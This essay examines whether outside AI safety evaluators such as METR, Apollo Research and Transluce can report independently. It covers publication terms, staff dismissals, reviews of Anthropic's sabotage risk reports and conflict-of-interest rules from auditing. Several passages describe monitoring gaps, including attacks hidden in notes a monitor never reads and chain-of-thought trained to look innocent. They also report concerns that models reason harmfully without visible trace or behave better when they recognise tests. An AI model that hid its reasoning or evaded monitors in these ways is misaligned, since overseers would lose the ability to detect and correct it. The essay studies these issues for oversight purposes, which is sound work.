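An assessment usually starts with a non-disclosure agreement, in which the evaluator promises to keep what it learns confidential. Such an agreement is hard to avoid, because a developer's files contain trade secrets and sometimes information that would help an attacker. But it can prevent the evaluator from publishing anything about its work unless another term allows it.

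Access agreements often include a publication review, in which the evaluator sends the developer a draft to check for secrets before publication. Suppose an evaluator finds that a company's monitoring software misses 30 per cent of attacks because it reads only the end of each record. If the company can redact only dangerous details, it might remove the explanation, which an attacker could use, and leave the figure. If it can redact anything that isn't already public, it could remove the figure too, leaving a sentence about "significant weaknesses". If it has a right of approval, it can stop the whole report.

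A company with a right of approval may never need to reject a report. Evaluators who have spent months on a report want people to read it, so they will be tempted to write one the company will accept.

Either side may also be able to end an assessment early. If the developer does so, the evaluator may have too little evidence for a report. An evaluator can resign in protest, but unless it has the right to explain why, the public won't learn the reason and may not learn that it resigned.

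Some agreements let evaluators escalate a concern beyond the staff they normally deal with. Transluce, for example, can go as far as a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. A government would be more independent, but an evaluator that has promised confidentiality may need permission or legal protection to report a serious concern to one. Escalation can get a danger fixed without the public hearing about it.

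### Publication terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic had more power over METR's reports at the start of 2026 than at the end. When METR reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report, Anthropic could veto publication. METR said the process was still a pilot and that it aimed to allow only redactions in such reviews in future. Anthropic did not use the veto and redacted nothing. It also let METR say publicly throughout that the review was under way, which made the veto less useful because people could have asked what had happened if no review appeared. According to Boero, Anthropic could no longer veto METR's conclusions by October, when METR's team moved into the company.

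METR published its own approach to transparency on 14 October 2026. In the assessment it published the following month, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any of its findings depended significantly on the missing material. This right is modest but useful, because it lets readers who might otherwise assume that METR had no better evidence see when a conclusion rests mainly on hidden material and decide how far to trust METR's judgement.

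Apollo Research has a similar right at OpenAI. According to the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo will publish two reports, one on the behaviour that training rewards and the other on testing, internal use and whether OpenAI could detect subversion. Each will describe Apollo's methods, conclusions and limitations, including questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even the evidence for a conclusion, but it may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

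Apollo has less freedom to use what it hears in conversation. It can't publish information from discussions with OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was offline for a week, Apollo could look for a gap in the system's records or ask OpenAI to confirm the outage. If the records don't show the outage and OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and how it limits the conclusions, but not the outage itself. This rule stops Apollo from publishing an employee's mistake as fact, but it also lets OpenAI decide whether Apollo can publish anything that nobody wrote down.

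| Assessment | What the developer can stop or remove | What the evaluator can tell readers about it |
|---|---|---|
| METR's review of an Anthropic report, October 2025 | Confidential information; METR had only an informal understanding that Anthropic would leave its conclusions alone | Whether Anthropic's redactions to its own report were reasonable |
| METR's review of an Anthropic report, May 2026 | Sensitive information; Anthropic could also veto the whole review | That the review was under way, and whether Anthropic had redacted anything |
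| METR's assessment of research at Anthropic, November 2026 | Any non-public information | Whether Anthropic had redacted anything, and whether findings depended on it |
| Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | How redactions and refused attestations affect its conclusions |

Apollo's terms are the only ones in the table that expressly protect unfavourable findings. The protection is limited because almost any criticism of an unreleased model will rest on confidential information. OpenAI can ask Apollo to delete the evidence for a criticism, though not the criticism itself. Readers would then have to take the criticism on trust, and OpenAI could dispute it more easily.

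### Private reports with optional summaries

An evaluator might instead give the developer a full private report and publish a summary only if the developer agrees. Suppose the private report describes 12 weaknesses in 60 pages, and the summary is two pages long. The developer learns about all 12 weaknesses and can start fixing them, but the public sees only the summary, or nothing if the developer objects to its wording.

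An evaluation is very close to consulting when the developer can block unfavourable findings from being published. The evaluator works for the developer, which receives everything of value, and nobody else can insist on seeing any of it. This can mislead the public more than ordinary consulting does. Unlike a consultant's private memo, a favourable summary looks like an outside check, even though the developer would have blocked an unfavourable one.

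An assessment differs from consulting in that the evaluator can publish a conclusion the developer dislikes without the developer's consent. An evaluator who lacks that freedom is a consultant, even if they refuse the developer's money.

Private advice is still worth having if everyone describes it accurately. OpenAI says its own researchers are the main audience for Goodfire's findings, so readers have little reason to mistake that work for an audit. An evaluator can also produce both a private report and a public one. METR's early-2026 pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI examined the risk of losing control of AI and led to a public report, according to Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that advised METR and helped negotiate the agreements behind the pilot.

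### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety employees

Publication terms govern what an evaluator can do with the information it receives, but the AI company's employees decide much of what it is told. In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed an employee whose job was to talk to METR.

The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety team and accused them of sharing confidential company information with an outside AI safety organisation (relayed in Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*). The three were Tomek Korbak, who had been METR's technical contact at OpenAI for the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in; Mikita Balesni, who had also worked on OpenAI's side of that investigation; and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager.

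OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information outside its established procedures. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, including clear violations of its policies on handling information (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). It did not give details or connect the dismissals with METR or the Hugging Face incident. In a later statement, OpenAI said it had acted after a thorough investigation (quoted in CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It also denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

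The three gave their own account in a four-page letter on 8 October. They denied any foul play in their dealings with METR. They also denied leaking concerns about OpenAI's ability to monitor its Astra model to The Information, a technology news site. Forlini reports that each had heard or inferred a different reason for the dismissal:

- Korbak said OpenAI told him, verbally but not in writing, that it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
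- Wang said OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting, and that its IT staff had not acted on her request to remove it.
- Balesni believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. The letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

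Korbak's account and OpenAI's may both be true. If Korbak gave METR something that OpenAI's rules barred him from sharing, OpenAI could say it dismissed him for breaking those rules, and he could say it was for how he talked to METR. Outsiders can't judge whether he went too far without knowing what he shared and what his instructions were. Wang's explanation doesn't involve METR, so the newspaper's account may not fit all three cases.

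Any company needs to be able to discipline an employee who gives away secrets without permission. But OpenAI has not disclosed the details of this case, and an employee who doesn't know what Korbak did wrong can avoid repeating it only by telling evaluators less. METR would find this hard to detect or report, because an engineer who decides not to mention something hasn't refused a request.

The letter also warned that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access. OpenAI did not end the work and agreed on new assessments with METR in November. That month it limited Apollo's conversations to approved staff, but nothing published so far shows that the dismissals led to this rule. METR had published its report on the Hugging Face incident in late August, before the dismissals, so any effect on candour would show up in later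 work.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's sabotage reports

METR's published reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the best available record of how candid an evaluator has been under voluntary access. In October 2025, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 was low. Its main disagreement was with Anthropic's argument that a model planning something harmful would have to work it out in writing, where monitors could see it. METR thought Opus 4 could in theory do a good deal of harmful reasoning by something like instinct, with no sign of it in the tests.

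METR grades its objections as minor, significant or critical. An earlier draft of the review had 17 minor and six significant issues, and the published version had nine minor and three significant ones. METR said that Anthropic had revised its report to address many of the objections, and that some of the remaining issues were new. It also said that it had not changed its conclusions or tone because of Anthropic's publication review. The number of issues could have fallen because Anthropic took good advice or because METR softened its findings. Readers can't check which explanation is right because the review gives only totals for the earlier draft, not a list of issues.

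An evaluator's private questions can lead a company to correct its own report, as an exchange between METR and Anthropic shows. If a company rewards or penalises a model for what it writes in its chain of thought, the model may learn to write innocent-looking reasoning, which makes monitoring less reliable. Anthropic first told METR that its training had put a negligible amount of this pressure on the models. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR told readers about the correction, though it couldn't publish Anthropic's full answers to its written questions.

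METR also published several limits on its own work. To check Anthropic's answers for misrepresentation, it wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers and let METR contact them in private, but METR had interviewed only one person by the time it published. It also couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into newer models. A footnote discloses that a few METR staff had given informal feedback on early drafts of the report before the official review began, so METR was, to a small extent, reviewing its own work.

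Anthropic also asked METR to judge the redactions in the public version of its report. METR, which had read the redacted text, considered the redactions relatively small and reasonable on balance. It found that only the redacted material on differences between models mattered to its own conclusions, and it persuaded Anthropic to publicly describe what that material covered.

METR (2026) reviewed two versions of Anthropic's next sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6, and published both reviews in March. It agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", though it considered several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. It worried most that the model might have recognised some of Anthropic's tests as tests and behaved better during them. METR also knew of some mildly harmful behaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed, which suggested that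 the assessment might have missed more.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the version that Anthropic sent on 3 March. METR advised readers to use its other review, of the 11 February version, because that was the version it first received. An evaluator that wanted to spare Anthropic embarrassment would probably have recommended the review of the later version.

METR was candid that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Some of its confidence therefore came from evidence that didn't exist when Anthropic decided to release the model.

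### The original and updated reviews of May 2026

METR was more critical of Anthropic's argument about automated research. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Its main evidence was a survey in which 16 employees judged whether the model, with modest improvements to the tools around it, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

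The lowest answer employees could choose in the survey was "unlikely", meaning a chance below 50 per cent. METR pointed out that someone who put the chance at 1 per cent would have given the same answer as someone who put it at 49 per cent. Employees also read in the survey's opening line that Anthropic would use it to help rule the dangerous capability in or out, and METR thought the survey's framing might have nudged them towards playing down what the model could do.

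Five employees first chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted only those five to clarify what they meant, and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR learned this from its correspondence with Anthropic, so an evaluator that had read only the published report would have missed it.

METR sent Anthropic a list of its disagreements on 25 March, a draft on 14 April and two finished reviews on 27 April. In the original review METR assessed Anthropic's text as it stood, and in the updated review it assumed that Anthropic would make certain corrections.

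| Question | Original review | Updated review |
|---|---|---|
| Does Anthropic's report adequately support its conclusion? | No | No |
| Does it present the evidence accurately? | One significant issue, because Anthropic counted a missing answer as a "no" | No issues, if Anthropic corrects the count |
| Does it describe the survey question accurately? | One minor issue, because Anthropic left out the word "modest" and so slightly overstated the result | Issue removed, if Anthropic adds the word |
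| Does METR itself think the risk is very low? | Yes, because of evidence from outside the report | Yes, for the same reason |

The updated review is no less critical on the main point. In the summary, though, METR reports no issues with how Anthropic presented the evidence, and mentions only in a footnote that this depended on a correction. METR again recommended the original. Publishing both versions was a clear improvement on the totals from October 2025, because anyone can see which two complaints METR dropped from the updated review and why.

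METR's verdict was blunt, but it agreed with Anthropic about the danger. It based that agreement on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated a dangerous field of science. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion without that outside evidence.

METR found no "critical" issues in a report it considered inadequate because it reserves that grade for problems serious enough to affect its view of the main conclusion. The number of critical issues therefore reflects how dangerous METR thinks a model is more than it reflects the quality of the company's argument.

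METR also raised a significant objection to Anthropic's focus on whether AI could fully automate research, arguing that partial automation could be dangerous too. If AI systems ran all the experiments and people only chose the direction, progress could still speed up enormously. Later in the year, METR tried to measure that acceleration from inside Anthropic.

### A published conclusion without most of its evidence

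When METR published its assessment of research at Anthropic in November 2026, it could state its most general conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and warned that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they hid.

Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a plausible safety reason, since methods that speed up AI research could speed up the whole industry. These methods are also what competitors would most like to know, which is a commercial reason to redact them. Both reasons call for the same redactions, so outsiders can't tell how much each contributed.

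In its accompanying review of Anthropic's August risk report, METR described every redaction that was important to its conclusions. METR had also read Anthropic's private version of the report, so it could compare that version with the public one.

In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) compares Anthropic's public and private accounts of how much AI had sped up its research. The public version said the speedup was considerable but had not yet reached a doubling. The private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic considered more likely to be too high than too low, though it said the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

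The public statement was true, since 1.97 is less than two, but it suggested a wider margin than the private version supported. METR, an outsider with access to both versions, pointed this out. For the rest of the assessment, readers mostly have to take METR's word, because they can't redo the analysis without the missing evidence.

### Suppressed findings and abandoned assessments

METR's record shows that an evaluator with only voluntary access can publish harsh criticism, even when the company could have vetoed it. But although METR questioned Anthropic's reasoning in October 2025 and in March, May and November 2026, it agreed each time that the risk of catastrophe was low or very low. It came closest to an unwelcome verdict in November, when it found that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold.

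METR may have been right each time. But the public has not yet seen what happens when an evaluator wants to write that a model is too dangerous to use. All these reviews also concern Anthropic, which cooperated with them, so they provide little evidence of how a less willing company would treat a critical draft. A company can also avoid a bad review by not allowing one.

The bigger gap is the assessments that outsiders never hear about. Suppose evaluators begin 20 assessments in a year, of which 12 are reassuring and eight are critical. Developers allow all the reassuring reports to be published but block five of the critical ones. The public then sees 15 reports, 80 per cent of them reassuring, when the true share is 60 per cent. The overall picture would be too favourable even if every published report were honest.

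If the public had a list of all 20 assessments, it would know that five had produced no report. People would suspect the worst about those five, so developers would gain much less by blocking a report. This is why it mattered that Anthropic gave permission to mention the spring 2026 review while it was under way.

Evaluators' secrecy makes such a list hard to compile. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved may know which developer they are working with on an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. The policy protects the trust that gives METR its access. It also means that most of METR's staff might not know if a developer stopped one of these assessments.

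Several kinds of data would help to reveal what is missing:

- A register of every assessment, which the evaluator would open when work begins and close by recording whether it published, postponed or abandoned a report. The entry could name the developer after a delay if an earlier announcement would reveal an unreleased model.
- A list of what the evaluator asked for and what the developer refused. Transluce plans to publish one for its pilot at OpenAI.
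- The issues in the first complete draft compared with those in the published report, with a reason for each one that disappeared. In May 2026 METR explained how its two finished reviews differed, but not how they differed from the draft it had sent Anthropic on 14 April.
- A log of redactions that records the kind of information removed, the company's reason and whether the evaluator agreed.
- The access that each evaluator received after each report, so that researchers could test whether critical evaluators are less likely to return.

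Legislators can already ask for some of this information. On 9 September 2026, the office of US Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) asked OpenAI why it had supplied data from only a limited period for the Hugging Face investigation, and whether it had denied METR and Redwood anything they requested. It also asked whether they had received unrestricted access to the relevant logs for the agents' entire period of operation. A full answer would let readers distinguish what the investigators looked for and didn't find from what they had no chance to see.

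Even together, these data would miss a finding that an evaluator decided not to write down. The doubts inside Arthur Andersen and the rating agencies became public largely because Senate investigators obtained internal notes and emails after the damage was done. Evaluators could deliberately preserve similar material by depositing their first drafts and working notes in an archive that neither they nor the developer could alter, and that investigators could open after a serious incident. Researchers would have more reason to make their notes and published reports agree if they knew that someone might later compare the two.

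## Rules that separate advice from assessment

An archive of drafts would help investigators only after something had gone wrong. Many industries also have rules on when an assessor may advise the organisation it judges. After scandals such as Enron's collapse, lawmakers and regulators wrote several of these rules with paid assessors in mind. A rule about income may not cover an evaluator that works for access rather than fees, so it matters which threat each rule addresses.

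### Disclosure

The mildest rule lets an assessor give advice as long as it tells readers. Readers who know the assessor recommended a safeguard can give less weight to the assessor's praise for it. GovAI suggests that access agreements could require assessors to disclose relevant financial, professional and personal conflicts.

Assessors can disclose any of the five threats to independence, but disclosing a threat doesn't remove it. METR (2026) began its summary of tests on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 with a note on independence. In it, METR explained that it was working unpaid and wrote the first draft, that Anthropic could then review and edit the text, and that METR approved the final version. Readers can't tell from this whether Anthropic changed the wording or, if it did, what it changed.

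METR was franker in its Frontier Risk Report, where it disclosed that its need for good relations with the companies had affected some of its decisions. It let companies drop out silently and set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main question. METR stands by its conclusions, but readers can't tell how much to correct for the missing claims.

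People may correct too little even when they know about a conflict. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, asked students to guess the value of the coins in a jar. The guessers saw the jar briefly from a distance and earned more for accuracy. Advisers examined it closely and suggested a value. Some advisers earned more if the guess was accurate, and others if it was high. The averages, to the nearest dollar, were:

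| What the adviser was paid for | Adviser's suggestion | Guess |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate guess | $16 | $14 |
| A high guess, without the guesser knowing | $20 | $17 |
| A high guess, with the guesser knowing | $24 | $18 |

Guessers who knew about the conflict subtracted about $6 from the advice instead of $3, but the advisers had raised their suggestions by $4, so disclosure left the guessers worse off. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers exaggerated to make up for the discount they expected, or felt freer to exaggerate once the guesser had been warned.

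These advisers were strangers with no reputation to lose, so we can infer little about AI evaluators from the size of the effect. Disclosure can also deter conflicts of interest. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) found that advisers who could avoid a conflict were more likely to do so if they would have to disclose it. A disclosure rule is probably most useful when an evaluator knows, before it agrees to advise a company, that it will have to publish its advice.

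An evaluator can weaken disclosure by being vague, such as by reporting that it has advised on safety frameworks without saying what it suggested. Confidential contracts make checking even harder. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), which applies AEF-1 to twelve evaluation projects, had to judge independence from outward signs because the contract terms were undisclosed.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) argues that disclosure and recusal (stepping aside from a decision) can manage financial conflicts, but that political and ideological conflicts are harder to identify and contain. An evaluator's attachment to its own advice is also hard to identify, because it doesn't appear in financial records.

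### Separate teams

An organisation can both advise a developer and assess its safeguards, but give the two jobs to different people. Assessors then don't judge safeguards they designed, which reduces self-review, and they have spent less time with the developer's engineers, which reduces familiarity. But the organisation still has the same interest in keeping the developer happy.

In 2020 the UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, asked the four largest accounting firms to separate their audit practices from their other businesses by June 2024. It wanted each audit practice to have independent oversight and separate accounts. It also said that audit partners as a group should not persistently take home more than auditing earns. The pay rule may matter most, because an audit partner who gets no share of consulting profits has less reason to protect them.

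The two businesses still have the same name and owners, though. In Baghai and Becker's study of rating agencies in India, separate subsidiaries usually sold the advice, but the agencies still gave higher ratings to the companies that bought it.

Separation is also hard to maintain in a small organisation. At an evaluator with about 35 employees, the person assessing a safeguard may have lunch with the colleague who recommended it, and both may report to the same manager. Formal rules can do little about a casual remark that the developer has worked hard on the problem.

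Two American heart associations use a narrower separation, which Bak-Coleman cites as good practice. If an expert on one of their guideline panels has ties to a company whose product competes with the one under discussion, the expert can join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations. An AI evaluator could similarly let an adviser explain a developer's systems to the assessment team but not help decide the verdict. The team would still have the adviser's knowledge, although a persuasive adviser could still influence the people who decide.

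### Cooling-off periods

A cooling-off period makes an assessor wait between advising a company and judging it. Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires one for the annual audits of online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The auditor must not have provided the company with other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and must promise not to provide any in the 12 months afterwards.

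The wait before an audit makes auditors less likely to review their own work. The wait afterwards makes it harder for a company to reward a lenient auditor with consulting work. It therefore addresses the hope of future sales, which Causholli and colleagues thought more dangerous than existing fees. A company and its auditor could still have an unspoken understanding that consulting work will follow once the twelve-month wait ends.

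Some rules require a cooling-off period when people move between an auditor and a company it audits. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act bars an accounting firm from auditing a company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on that company's audit at the firm within the previous year. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between AI companies and their auditors.

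A fixed waiting period can end while the developer is still using the advice. Suppose that in January 2027 an evaluator proposes a threshold for stronger safeguards, and the developer keeps it in its safety framework until 2030. After a 12-month wait, the evaluator could judge whether its own threshold was low enough, with just as much of its reputation at stake as before. It would make more sense for the restriction to last as long as the developer uses the advice.

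The Digital Services Act doesn't completely rule out self-review. If the auditor's opinion is not fully positive, Article 37 requires the auditor to recommend specific measures. The company then has a month to adopt a report explaining how it will carry them out, or why it won't. The same auditor can return each year, for up to ten consecutive years, and check changes that it recommended. But the company must eventually publish both the audit report and its own report, apart from confidential material, so outsiders can criticise the recommendations as well as the company's response.

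### Limits on income

The EU's 2014 audit regulation limits how much permitted consulting an auditor can sell to banks, insurers and listed companies that it audits. After three consecutive years of such sales, its consulting fees from a client can't exceed 70 per cent of the average audit fee over those years. If the audit cost an average of €10 million a year, the auditor could earn at most €7 million from consulting in the fourth year.

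The cap reduces self-interest but allows a good deal of self-review, because an auditor could design something important for a small fee. The auditor can also loosen the cap by charging more for the audit, or restart the three-year count by selling no consulting for a year.

Under another provision, an audit firm that receives more than 15 per cent of its total fees from one client for three years running must tell the client's audit committee and discuss safeguards. This comes closer to the concern in economic theory, which is how much the firm would lose if the client left.

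Neither limit affects an evaluator that takes no fees. Regulators could in principle cap the share of an evaluator's research that relies on one developer's models, but the evaluator would have to stop studying a developer just when it had found something worth following up. Access also provides the evidence for the assessment, so limiting it weakens the assessment in a way that limiting consulting fees does not.

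### Bans

Section 201 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act prohibits an accounting firm from selling eight kinds of service to a listed US company while auditing it:

- bookkeeping
- designing or installing financial information systems
- valuations and fairness opinions
- actuarial work
- internal auditing
- management and human resources work
- brokerage, investment advice and investment banking
- legal work, and expert work unrelated to the audit.

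The regulator can add to the list of banned services. The audit committee of the client's board must approve other services, including most tax advice. The SEC's rules allow the first five banned services if it is reasonable to conclude that the auditor won't have to audit the results, so the ban on those five is mainly meant to stop auditors from reviewing their own work. The EU's list is longer and covers much tax work. EU rules also bar a firm that designs a company's financial controls from auditing the company's accounts for that year or the next.

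When a ban lists forbidden services, firms are tempted to relabel one as a permitted service. The SEC's 2009 rule for rating agencies instead defines the forbidden act. An agency can't rate a product if it has made recommendations to the seller about the product's structure or assets. It can still explain what its model predicts for a proposed deal.

In the hypothetical mortgage pool described earlier, the rule would let the analyst report that the top tranche failed by $4 million and that the model predicted heavy losses in one city, but not recommend removing $10 million of that city's mortgages. A bank that hears the explanation can still work out the recommendation for itself, then keep submitting new versions until one passes. The rule therefore stops analysts from designing deals but does less to stop banks from tailoring them to the model.

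The strictest of these rules is an international standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1, for organisations that certify companies' management systems, such as their procedures for quality or information security. A certifier can't offer consultancy on management systems to anyone. If it has carried out internal audits for a company, the usual safeguard is to wait at least two years before certifying the system. An auditor who finds a fault must record the requirement it breaks and the evidence, and discuss them with the company, but must not suggest the cause or the solution. Auditors can still give general information, such as what a requirement means. They could abuse this by presenting advice meant for the client as a description of what other companies do.

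### What changed after restrictions on auditors and analysts

Restricting advice doesn't always improve assessments. In 2005 and 2006 the US audit regulator stopped auditors from selling some tax services to their clients. Lennox (2016), in *Did the PCAOB's Restrictions on Auditors' Tax Services Improve Audit Quality?*, compared companies that had to cut their purchases sharply with companies the rules barely affected. Audit quality did not improve in the first group relative to the second. That fits the earlier finding by Kinney and colleagues that companies buying more tax services from their auditors had fewer restatements.

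Stock analysts became harsher around the time of a similar reform. In 2002 US rules stopped investment bankers from supervising their firms' analysts, banned paying analysts for particular banking deals, and made firms publish how many of their ratings were "buy", "hold" and "sell". *Buys, Holds, and Sells* (Barber, Lehavy and colleagues, 2006) reports that the share of "buy" ratings fell from about 74 per cent in mid-2000 to about 42 per cent in mid-2003, while "sell" ratings rose from about 2 to 17 per cent.

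The reform can't explain the whole change, because the decline began two years earlier and share prices were collapsing. Publishing the distribution of ratings may also have embarrassed some firms into issuing more "sell" ratings. Still, the ban on using research meant for investors as a favour to banking clients addressed a direct conflict of interest, whereas it was never clear that tax advice harmed audits. A ban on advice in AI should likewise focus on the advice most likely to distort an assessor's verdict.

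### What AEF-1 requires

The AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1, its standard for outside evaluations, in December 2025. Evaluators, including METR staff, wrote these rules for themselves, and Transluce founded and chairs the forum, according to Transluce's *Governance*.

**Control.** Section 2.2 requires that the developer "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator", so a developer could not hire an evaluator it owned for an independent assessment. Bak-Coleman objects that a competitor could control the evaluator instead. OpenAI could in theory control the evaluator that assesses Anthropic, and the evaluator might then be too harsh. As an example of a related tie, he cites Anthropic's investment in Goodfire, which now works at OpenAI, though he notes that the public announcements don't show that Anthropic controls Goodfire.

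A ban on financial control still allows ordinary fees. Transluce's conflict policy, which it wrote to be consistent with AEF-1, allows paid evaluations. The forum's later open letter is more specific and rules out any payment or reward that depends on the findings.

Section 2.4 requires evaluators to disclose any stake a competitor holds in them. The standard also addresses shares held directly by a spouse, an equivalent partner or a dependant. Bak-Coleman's invented evaluator avoids this rule by giving his shares to his sister.

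The checklist's employment question covers only people who "simultaneously" work for the developer or a direct competitor. Bak-Coleman objected that this misses past work and job offers. An evaluator that finished redesigning a developer's monitoring system last month could truthfully answer "No" and begin assessing it today.

Section 2.4 of AEF-1 also requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts "relevant to the evaluation", and section 2.3 requires them to publish and follow a conflict-of-interest policy. These general duties are the best defence of AEF-1 against Bak-Coleman's examples, because an honest evaluator would have to mention the job offer or the redesigned system even though no specific question covers it. METR did disclose its evaluator's job talks. But specific questions matter most with evaluators who are less forthcoming or don't recognise their own conflict.

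Bak-Coleman also complains that the standard runs to about 19 pages without engaging with the large literature on conflicts of interest, while the policy used by leading medical journals is about one page long. By his count, a third of the standard's 39 references are to the forum's own members or authors. Length is a minor fault, but AEF-1's employment question lacks the look-back period that medicine's rules include. The forum could close this gap, which is the largest, by copying a look-back period from those rules.

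The forum's side has offered little in this argument so far. People involved in AEF-1 sent Bak-Coleman the standard after he criticised the forum in November 2026. He published his objections to the standard on 3 December, so they have had little time to answer.

Another gap is advice given in exchange for access. The limit on commercial business in the AI Evaluator Forum's letter would exclude many paid consultants but doesn't cover unpaid advice. An evaluator could write half of a developer's safety framework for free, then assess the company without breaking that condition. Asking "Has the evaluator advised on anything it is now judging, and did the developer follow the advice?" would reveal this.

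### The evaluators' own policies

METR, Apollo Research and Transluce all limit financial conflicts, but they disagree about whose money is acceptable. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that developers should generally pay a fair market price for evaluations, as clients do in established industries. METR takes no money from AI companies. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* permits paid evaluations, though Transluce had not done any by early November 2026.

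| | METR | Apollo Research | Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fees from developers | Takes none | Asks for the market rate, whatever the outcome | May accept them, and discloses them |
| Donations and grants | Refuses donations from employees of frontier companies | Refuses grants and investments from organisations it evaluates | Accepts donations from developers and their employees |
| Staff with a conflict | Reduces the conflict where possible and discloses what remains | Removes anyone with a financial interest from the evaluation | Removes anyone who works for the developer or has a significant financial interest in it |

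Transluce received 32 per cent of its 2025 revenue from Anthropic employees and 6 per cent from OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations from their personal wealth. Under the EU's audit rules, an audit firm that received 32 per cent of its fees from one client for three years would have to discuss safeguards. The comparison is loose, because individual donors can disagree with their employer and Anthropic gave Transluce nothing. But the employees may own shares in Anthropic, and Transluce would find it hard to replace a third of its income.

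Bak-Coleman doubts that placing a charity between AI investors and an evaluator removes the investors' influence, and asks how people would feel about a similar arrangement in the oil industry. This is a strong objection about appearances, but it is less clear whether such donors affect findings, since many presumably give because they want AI companies to face tougher scrutiny.

These policies cover money in much more detail than advice. Neither Apollo's published norms nor Transluce's policy restricts advising a developer and later assessing it, and METR's public summary of its policy doesn't mention the issue. Yet METR does both, and its *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) lists advice on companies' safety policies among METR's high-priority projects.

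METR's test of whether full disclosure would reduce an outsider's trust could fill this gap. As worded, the test applies to individual staff members, but METR could also ask whether a reader would trust its verdict on a safety framework less after seeing every change it had suggested. However, METR has to imagine the outsider's reaction, and people are poor judges of how biased they look. Publishing the suggestions would let outsiders judge for themselves.

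Brundage and colleagues propose stronger supervision. In their executive summary, they call for financial disclosure and for standard contract terms that make it harder to shop for a lenient auditor. They don't list a ban on non-audit services among these safeguards, and a cooling-off period for people who change jobs wouldn't stop an auditing organisation from selling advice to its client. They want audit reports to include recommendations, and companies to have a structured chance to correct factual errors, so they see some advice as part of an audit.

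They also propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees US accounting firms, which could withdraw an AI auditor's accreditation. AEF-1 has no comparable penalty because evaluators don't need a licence, though one that answers the checklist misleadingly risks its reputation.

### Where assessment ends and design begins

ISO's ban on suggesting causes would be too strict for AI. Suppose an evaluator attacks a developer's monitoring software 100 times, and 30 attacks succeed. The developer can do little with that number alone. If the evaluator adds that in all 30 the attacker had hidden its plans in notes that the software never reads, the developer knows what is wrong. The evaluator has still only explained its evidence.

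The evaluator can also say what a repair must achieve, for example that the software should catch attacks planned in notes, and then test the repaired version. This is still assessment, because the developer chooses how to fix the problem and the evaluator can report failure without criticising its own design. Publishing the requirement before the retest would let other experts object if it was too easy to meet.

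The evaluator is doing design work when it tells the developer to add a second monitoring model, writes that model's instructions and chooses how suspicious an action must be to raise an alarm. Someone else should then judge whether the repair is adequate. The evaluator could still assess areas the repair doesn't affect, such as how the developer protects its models from theft.

The same rule should apply to advice about tests. METR was doing assessment when it told OpenAI that errors in ProtocolQA were inflating scores, because it was reporting a fault in the evidence. But if an evaluator designs a replacement test and the developer relies on it to declare a model safe, another organisation should check whether the test measures the danger.

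Advice is harder to separate from assessment when evaluating safety frameworks, because there is often no agreed standard. An evaluator can say that a threshold is too vague to apply, or that the company's own evidence contradicts it. If the evaluator proposes the exact threshold, someone else should judge whether it is low enough.

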